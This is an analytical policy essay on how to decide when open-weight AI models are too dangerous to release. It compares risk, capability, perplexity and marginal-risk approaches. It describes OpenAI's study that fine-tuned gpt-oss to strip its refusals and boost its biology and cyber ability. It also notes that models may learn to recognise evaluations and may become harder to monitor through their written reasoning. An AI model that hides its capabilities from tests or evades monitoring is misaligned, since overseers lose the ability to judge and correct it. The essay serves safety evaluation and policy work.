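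In theory, a risk threshold is the better guide because the public cares about harm. It also allows a company to apply the same standard to different dangers. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for biology and cyberattacks may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and a company that needs a low estimate to release its model has a reason to produce one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

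An example with invented numbers shows how to turn an acceptable level of risk into a capability threshold. Suppose that ten groups attempt a biological attack each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is then 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰, or about 1%. Suppose the government will let a model add at most half a percentage point to this. If all ten groups can use the model, it reaches the limit when it raises each group's chance to about 0.15%. The capability threshold is therefore the level of help that makes an attempt one and a half times as likely to succeed.

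Now suppose the model is closed and the company's checks keep eight of the ten groups from using it. Only two groups benefit, so the model can raise each one's chance to about 0.35% before it reaches the same limit. This is why Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. With five groups instead of ten, the open-weight model could raise each group's chance to 0.2%, rather than 0.15%, before reaching the limit.

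Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict. They also argue that regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision can vary widely, even between OpenAI's own documents. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.

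### What developers' frameworks provide for open release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with open release in two places. It includes "releasing weights" among the changes that can make an earlier assessment of a model outdated. It also tells testers to match their methods to the access that people will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework, but mainly to cover dangers that arise during training and testing.

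The framework's safeguards suit closed models much better than open-weight ones. OpenAI lists three ways to show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm with a model: it reliably refuses to help them, monitoring catches them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights undermines all three. An open-weight model at the High level would therefore be very unlikely to qualify for release, unless OpenAI used an exception that lets it relax its safeguards when another developer has already released a comparable system without them.

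Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025) in some domains. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) discusses the release of model weights in connection with theft and warns that it "may enable the removal of any safeguards", which is also true when a company publishes the weights on purpose.

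Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, from April 2026, defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control over AI, and derives its thresholds from them. An earlier version, the *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, presented its thresholds alongside the company's record of "open sourcing AI research and models for over a decade".

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also uses capability thresholds to trigger stronger security and deployment controls. The paper objects that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what developers must do as models improve but contain "little about who downstream may obtain that capability". This omission is serious for open-weight models, since anyone can obtain the capability. The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote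 for Z.AI and Concordia AI comes closer to addressing this, because it makes the form of release part of the decision.

### Testing what an attacker could make of the weights

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm partly by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change.

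Their own results show that such a test can mislead. On a set of open-ended questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers fine-tuned it, it beat the expert benchmark of about 20%. A regulator who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model had no dangerous knowledge, when it had been trained not to share that knowledge.

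How thoroughly testers should examine a model depends on who will get its weights. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of user: ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams who can retrain a model fully, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. An open-weight release reaches all four, whereas a closed service can try to keep some of them out, so Tse and colleagues want testers to estimate what the best-resourced users could achieve. Testers need access to the weights and the model's internal workings to do this, because asking the model ordinary questions gives only a minimum estimate of what a modified version could do.

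Few developers have published tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it before release as an attacker might. Researchers also have no standard procedure for such tests. Even a simple fine-tuning attack can vary in length, training method and how strongly each example changes the model. People can also alter weights in other ways, such as by editing or removing parts of the network.

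### The gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI studied gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, before the company published its weights in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but was unable to build a comparable model from scratch. Taking the attacker's role, they trained the model further with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattack. They did not do the same for AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the High level there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

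They compared the altered gpt-oss with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level, so if the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was probably below that level too.

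In biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist questions and taught it to search the web more effectively. The table shows how this version did on OpenAI's four internal tests.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
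| Open-ended questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from all three |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | Lower | Clearly higher |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives a slightly different result for practical knowledge, placing gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model. The difference is small either way, and some of the tests had margins of error of several points. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training in that skill.

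The researchers also checked whether OpenAI had made gpt-oss safer by cutting several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. Halving the data had apparently made little difference, although this does not show that removing hazardous material entirely would fail.

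The cyber training achieved much less. The model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text, and the researchers kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. Its score on those rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints.

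The gain was small for several reasons. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Web searches turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too soon, which the model's original training was already meant to correct. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching copied code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

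Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models. This conclusion helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights.

One weakness of the study supports that conclusion, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models and so probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. The other weaknesses make the conclusion less secure. The researchers had limited training data and simple tools, and they did not try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might get further. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below the High level, and OpenAI wanted to release o3 when it made that judgement.

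The cyber results are also out of date as a guide to newer models. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that every model they tested was well below the High level in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, and that September it declared Astra Critical.

### Cost, delay and judgement

Capability evaluations take far more work than checking a compute threshold, since a developer can calculate training compute by multiplying a few numbers. The gpt-oss study needed a leading laboratory's training system, questions written by specialists and help from an outside organisation. For Astra, OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might be Critical and took more than three weeks, until 1 September, to confirm it. A small developer would struggle to do the same work.

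The results also need interpretation, and a company that wants to publish a model may interpret ambiguous results in its own favour. OpenAI describes its decisions as a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that company's policy, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Supporters reply that only capability evaluations can show that a large model is harmless or that a small one is dangerous. A compute threshold treats all models above it alike, and a rule for open-weight models as a class treats all of those alike. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found such large differences in capability and risk among the ten most downloaded open-weight models that it advises against judging them as one group. A rule based on size would also miss any small open-weight models that reach the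 High level, which Wallace and colleagues expected might happen if progress continued.

Choosing a compute threshold also takes judgement, but governments make that judgement once, in public, for every developer. Capability evaluations require a separate judgement about each model, and at present the company that developed the model usually makes it.

Developers and regulators can reduce the cost by running cheap automated tests first and saving expert studies for models that do well on them. Using training compute as a first filter saves more work, but it misses the small dangerous models that capability tests are supposed to catch. To find those, a regulator must run at least the cheap tests on models below the compute threshold. OpenAI's framework covers distilled models only if their abilities have increased unexpectedly, so somebody must first notice the increase. Tse and colleagues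 would have developers test again after any material change to a model's data, training, tools or form of release, which would cover an update like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Evaluations give stronger grounds for blocking a model's release than for allowing it. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a minimum estimate of a model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. A model that passes a test before its developer publishes the weights could therefore fail the same test later.

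## The case for perplexity

The result of a capability evaluation depends on how hard the testers try, and training compute doesn't reflect how well the developer used it. Perplexity partly avoids both problems. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and two people who run the same model on the same text should get almost the same result. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity to help set limits on the development of more powerful models. Using it as a trigger for controls on open-weight releases would extend his proposal, but the arguments for the proposal are also relevant to open-weight models.

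### How to calculate it

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model on a text, a tester looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For a text of *T* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, the formula is:

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(each token | all the tokens before it)

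*L* is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or simply loss, and is measured in nats. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. People often use "perplexity" for both. The figures OpenAI published are log-perplexities.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2 after "I", then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.08, the negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.53. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.61. The perplexity is therefore 5, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. If a better model used an earlier mention of dessert to give "chocolate" a probability of 0.16, its log-perplexity would be 1.38 and its perplexity about 4.

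The test text has to be "held out", meaning the developer keeps it out of the training data. Otherwise a model could score well by memorising it.

### Why better prediction may need broader ability

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that prediction and compression are equivalent problems. A program that can predict which token is likely to come next can give likely tokens short codes and store the text in fewer bits. A model with a loss of 0.80 nats, or 1.15 bits, per token could compress a million tokens of code into about 144 kilobytes.

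To keep lowering its loss, a model has to learn more of the patterns in its training data. It learns grammar and common phrases first. After that, more and more of its remaining errors are on tokens that are hard to predict without some understanding of the subject. If an invoice lists 17 items at £23 each, a model can give the correct total a high probability only if it can multiply. To predict the expected output in a programmer's test of a function, it has to work out what the function does. To predict the next line of a security fix, it may have to find the flaw.

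Such tokens are rare, so a large gain in ability may change the average loss very little. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a body of code require real understanding, and that a new model gives each of them a probability of 0.5, up from 0.05 for the previous model. The loss on each of those tokens falls by 2.3, but the average loss falls by only 0.023.

A model could also lower its average loss by 0.023 if it raised the probability it assigned to the easiest half of the tokens from 0.90 to about 0.94, which might reflect only familiarity with a programming style. The average does not show which kind of improvement took place, so researchers have to test whether a lower loss means a more capable model.

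### Forecasting the loss

Developers can estimate a model's loss before they finish training it, and often before they start. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, led by Jordan Hoffmann, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two shrink as the model and its training data grow. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Doubling the data would have reduced this only to 1.91. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the formula and got different constants. The constants also depend on the training text and the model's design, so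 each developer has to fit its own curve.

According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and the actual loss was very close to the predicted one. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase.

A regulator could therefore ask for a perplexity forecast along with a compute estimate. The forecast would reflect efficient methods and well-chosen data, which a compute estimate does not. But it would not predict what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, remarked when OpenAI published its figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

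### Pachocki's figures and the proposed limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the losses of OpenAI's base models for the first time. Pachocki acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but argues that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it. OpenAI measured 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR.

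The table pairs the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) and Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (2026) report those associations. The second column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

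| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or stage | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing, which led to today's reasoning models |
| Below 0.80 | More than 45% | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A recent model | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
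| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Future models | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The differences in ability in the last column seem out of proportion to the changes in the second column. Only ten percentage points separate GPT-3.5 from the model behind the mathematical results. Supporters of the compression argument would expect this, because the hard tokens make up a small part of the text. But Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after the fact, and the models also differ in their post-training.

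Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because a benchmark quickly loses its value once models can solve most of it, while perplexity has remained "informative" since GPT-3.5. A model's perplexity can keep falling until it reaches the limit set by the unpredictability of the text itself.

The post proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow the first. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also presents the proposed limits as limits on developing models.

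The post does not say where the first limit should be. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not propose that range as a threshold. Abu-Fadel adds that the proposal leaves open which milestone would have to come first and who would check that companies complied.

Pachocki also acknowledges several limits to the measure. Written reasoning makes a model much better at solving problems but does not reduce its perplexity, so perplexity does not capture this source of ability. OpenAI used a small amount of held-out text. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and warns that developers may not be testing for them today. The proposal calls for other measurements alongside perplexity.

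OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR also welcomed it, describing perplexity as a natural metric to track and to set limits on. Anthropic's response was more mixed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

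### Is the curve real?

The losses of OpenAI's models fell slowly for more than three years and then much faster. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the published figures. The first falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and the second falls by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. A developer would take less than five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

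Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts this but thinks it is possible, partly because there is so little held-out text.

Ord has also objected to the use of code. OpenAI trained its recent models with more emphasis on code than its older ones, so their loss on a codebase could fall faster than their general ability rises. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. Ivanov calculated the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mix of other material, using three datasets for each. All the text was newer than the models' training data. Models that did well on one of these three categories generally did well on the others, so the choice of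 code made little difference.

That result weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it. Ivanov could not run the test on OpenAI's closed models. The agreement was also weaker between individual datasets than between the mixes, and OpenAI's test used text from a single codebase.

A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also have distorted the curve. Thezvi notes that OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. The new one has about twice as many possible tokens, so each token tends to cover more text and be harder to predict. An uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4. That change could not explain the sudden improvement in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

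Another explanation comes from gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research and unused computing capacity almost at once. If this is right, the curve shows a real improvement, but the new rate may not last. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks a similar burst of progress in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

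### Comparing laboratories

OpenAI's figures are errors per token, and different developers divide text into tokens differently. One tokenizer may treat "unbelievable" as a single token and another may split it into three. Once a model has seen "un" and "believ", the ending is easy to predict, so a model that splits words into more tokens makes more predictions, but many of them are easier. Its average loss per token is lower even if it is no better at predicting the text as a whole.

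Davidmanheim (2026) pointed this out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day Pachocki's post appeared. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, who have all worked at OpenAI, replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that correcting for the difference was easy.

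The correction is to divide the error by the number of bytes of text instead of the number of tokens. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an English letter usually takes up one. If *L* is the loss in nats per token and *b* the average number of bytes per token, then:

bits per byte = *L* / (*b* × ln 2)

Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Suppose Model A has a loss of 0.90 and a tokenizer that averages 4.5 bytes per token, and Model B has a loss of 0.80 and a tokenizer that averages 3.6 bytes per token.

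| | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.289 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 3.6 | 0.321 |

Model B has the lower loss per token, but Model A predicts the text better. A rule that applied to every model with a per-token loss below 0.85 would cover Model B but not Model A.

Bits per byte does not make figures from different tests comparable. Code is more predictable than conversation, and a model trained mostly on Chinese will look weak on English text. A model also predicts better when it is given more of the preceding text. A regulator would therefore have to test every model on the same text and give each one the same amount of context. Since most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, the text would need to include both Chinese and English.

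### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested the link in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They measured the bits per character of about 30 public models from different developers on recent web pages, code and mathematical papers. They compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The relationship was nearly linear in each field, with a correlation of about −0.95.

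A second study from 2024 gives some support to the idea of a threshold. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.AI, trained models of several sizes on the same data with the same tokenizer. Models with the same loss got similar benchmark scores whatever their size. On some harder benchmarks, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2, and then began to rise. That figure applies only to their data and tokenizer, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.80.

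DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3 gives the results of four open-weight base models on the Pile, a public collection of text, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. To compare loss with training compute, the last column lists each model's compute, estimated from the developers' published figures with the formula 6*ND*.

| Base model | Bits per byte on the Pile | MMLU score | Training compute (FLOP) |
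|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.542 | 84.4% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.548 | 87.1% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.606 | 78.4% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.638 | 85.0% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |

The EU's compute threshold separates Llama 3.1 405B from DeepSeek-V3, although they are about equally capable. Their losses are almost the same, so a perplexity threshold of 0.56 would have caught both. This is good evidence that perplexity can identify models that are capable because they were trained efficiently. But the same threshold would have missed Qwen2.5 72B, which had the highest loss of the four and still did better on the exam than Llama 3.1 405B. One likely reason is that Alibaba trained it on a lot of mathematics, code and other material that helps more with exams than with predicting the general text in the Pile.

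More recently, Ivanov used loss and release date to predict models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of ability that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. The two figures explained about 90% of the variation among the 19 models. Release date mattered a good deal, though, because models with the same loss became more capable over time as other methods improved. Similarly, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, despite almost three years of progress in post-training and reasoning between them.

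draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles evidence that a lower loss in the base model goes with a greater ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning. Whoever runs such a model has less to look at when checking what it is doing. Perplexity may therefore say something about how hard a model is to oversee as well as how capable it is.

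There are also theoretical reasons for caution. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* and the studies that followed it found correlations, which allow exceptions, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that some exceptions must exist for a class of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. If such a model predicts any one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has a very low perplexity and still makes a mistake. The average loss over a text can easily hide such a mistake. In a text of 10,000 tokens, giving the correct token a probability of one in a thousand at a single point adds only 0.0007 to the average, however important that token is.

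The same paper finds that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity. Suppose a test offers two possible answers at each step. Model C is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8, so its loss is 0.50. Model D is right 85% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. It makes fewer mistakes, but each one adds much more to its loss, which is 0.70. Model D would have to be right about 89% of the time to match Model C's loss.

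Perplexity is a more reliable measure of ability for base models than for post-trained ones. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" found that the base model's confidence on a set of exam questions closely matched how often it was right, and that post-training made the match much worse. A regulator that measured perplexity after post-training could therefore mistake a change in confidence for a change in ability.

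### From pacing to release

To use perplexity as a release trigger, a regulator would choose a shared set of held-out text and a threshold in bits per byte. If a developer's base model scored at or below the threshold, a control would apply before the developer could publish the weights of that model or any model built from it.

Measuring loss is attractive mainly because it requires no elicitation. Testers do not have to find the right prompt, build tools or decide how long to let the model work. They also avoid refusals, which hid what gpt-oss knew about biological threats. A base model has not been trained to refuse, and the test measures only the probabilities it gives to ordinary text. Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognising evaluations. That would undermine many capability tests, but loss can be measured on ordinary code, which contains little to suggest a safety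 test.

The measurement also takes little compute and time. Running a model on existing text takes about 2*N* operations per token, where *N* is the number of active parameters, so testing a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 10¹⁸ operations. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at a third of its peak speed could do this in less than three hours, although a large model needs many chips just to hold its weights. OpenAI's evaluation of Astra took more than three weeks.

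Anyone with the base weights can repeat the calculation. Ivanov did so for 19 models without help from their developers, leaving out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on the available machine. Outsiders cannot verify a compute figure from the weights alone, because the same file could have come from an efficient training run or a wasteful one. If a developer reported a false loss to avoid a control, others could discover this soon after publication. It would be too late to recall the model, but the regulator could penalise the developer and examine its next model more closely.

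However, developers do not always publish the base weights. OpenAI, for example, released only the post-trained version of gpt-oss. Post-training makes a model better at answering questions but usually worse at predicting ordinary text, so the public version would tend to have a higher loss than the base model and might wrongly appear to fall outside the control. A perplexity rule would have to require developers to give the regulator the base weights, or at least let it test them.

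Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity was the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. The same argument applies to release controls. A small laboratory that matched last year's best base model with a tenth of the compute could stay below a compute threshold, but its model's perplexity would still reflect the improvement.

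A threshold is also easier to set for a release rule than for a pacing rule. Pachocki's limits would apply to the most advanced models, and nobody knows what abilities the next drop in loss will bring. Open-weight models tend to reach a given level some months after the best closed ones, so a regulator could base the threshold on what earlier closed models were able to do. If closed models first became dangerous in cybersecurity at a certain loss, the regulator could begin to examine open-weight models slightly before they reached it. The regulator would need the closed models' losses on the shared text, because OpenAI's published figures come from a private codebase and cannot be compared with anyone else's.

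Pachocki would let developers cross the line once they could understand and monitor their models better. That makes sense for a company that runs its own models, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor downloaded copies, however good the monitoring tools are. A release rule would also need a different condition, such as passing a set of capability tests that included hostile fine-tuning.

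A regulator could also measure a model's loss on text more closely related to the danger, such as unpublished laboratory procedures or recent security fixes. This might better indicate the model's usefulness to an attacker than its loss on general text. It would also help show whether a developer had removed hazardous material before pretraining, because a model trained without it should predict such text less well than its general ability would suggest. But a model might predict a laboratory procedure well without being able to help a novice carry it out, so developers and regulators would have to compare the losses with the results of capability evaluations before relying on them.

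On current evidence, perplexity is better suited to selecting models for testing than to deciding whether to release them. Ivanov estimates that the ECI scores of open-weight models with the same base perplexity rose about half as fast as those of the leading open-weight models, so a threshold that suits today's models would gradually become too lenient. A regulator could raise the threshold over time so that the control also covers models with higher perplexity. But no fixed schedule would be safe, because one advance in post-training could make an existing base model dangerous without changing its perplexity.

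## The case for judging added risk and readiness instead of a fixed limit

A fixed limit on compute, capability or perplexity gives the same result for a model whenever its developer publishes it. Critics object that the harm from a release also depends on circumstances outside the model, so the same weights might be too dangerous to publish at first but acceptable six months later. For example, a model that writes working exploits adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally good one, or if software companies have already fixed the flaws it can find.

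### Estimating what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added danger marginal risk. They define it as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. To estimate it, an analyst works through six steps for each kind of misuse, a method that comes from threat modelling in computer security.

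1. Identify the threat. The analyst describes the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that might be, since a lone hacker has different methods and resources from a state.
2. Describe the existing risk. People already send fraudulent emails and break into networks without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which include technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
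4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds nothing, while one that produces more illegal images than the police can investigate adds a great deal.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the new risk, including with tools built on open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two cases and got opposite results. In the first, finding flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk low. Hackers already had free automated tools, and defenders could run the same tools first or pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers also knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models to find flaws.

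The second case was fake sexual images of real people. Forgers had used Photoshop for years, but open image models posed a considerable marginal risk because they let people without any skill make such images of a specific person, and victims had already suffered harm. Many of the models could run on a phone, so a compute threshold high enough to spare small developers would not have covered them. Withholding new models would not have helped much either, because so many copies of existing ones were in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to act against models tailored to this use and the websites that spread the images.

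The low estimate for software flaws now looks less reliable. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not shift the balance much towards attackers. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cast doubt on the second assumption. Because the researchers wrote these assumptions down, as step six requires, anyone can see which part of the analysis needs redoing.

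They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six did not show that open models increase the risk, or that the models are safe. If the burden is on regulators to prove marginal risk before they can delay a release, developers will publish most models whose effects are unknown, and nobody can recall them later.

Kapoor and colleagues do not present their method as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks, and it covers only risks that someone has already identified.

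### Monitoring before restricting

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used similar reasoning in its July 2024 report on open weights, which President Biden had requested by executive order. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on what models can do, compare it with indicators chosen in advance, and restrict access or take other measures if the risk grew large enough. Longterm Wiki's *NTIA Report* describes this as a "wait and see" posture.

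The advice still involves thresholds, since officials must decide which test results would change the policy. It also works only if they have those results before the weights are published, as they did with Kimi K3. Moonshot put the model on its servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it and released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, had reached step 11, and the leading American closed models averaged 28.5. Officials therefore knew before the weights were released roughly how much K3 would add to what attackers could download, though neither institute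 had the power to stop Moonshot.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, argues that governments should plan for dangerous abilities to spread. She separates two aims that people often confuse. One is to watch the most advanced models at any given time, and large training runs are a good guide to which models those are. The other is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, out of everyone's hands. This is much harder because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

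Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls have been costly even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

Toner proposes instead using the "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it becomes widely available. Governments could use it to help power companies improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or to stockpile protective equipment. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* assigns part of this work to banks, social media platforms, security firms and companies that sell the ingredients of weapons.

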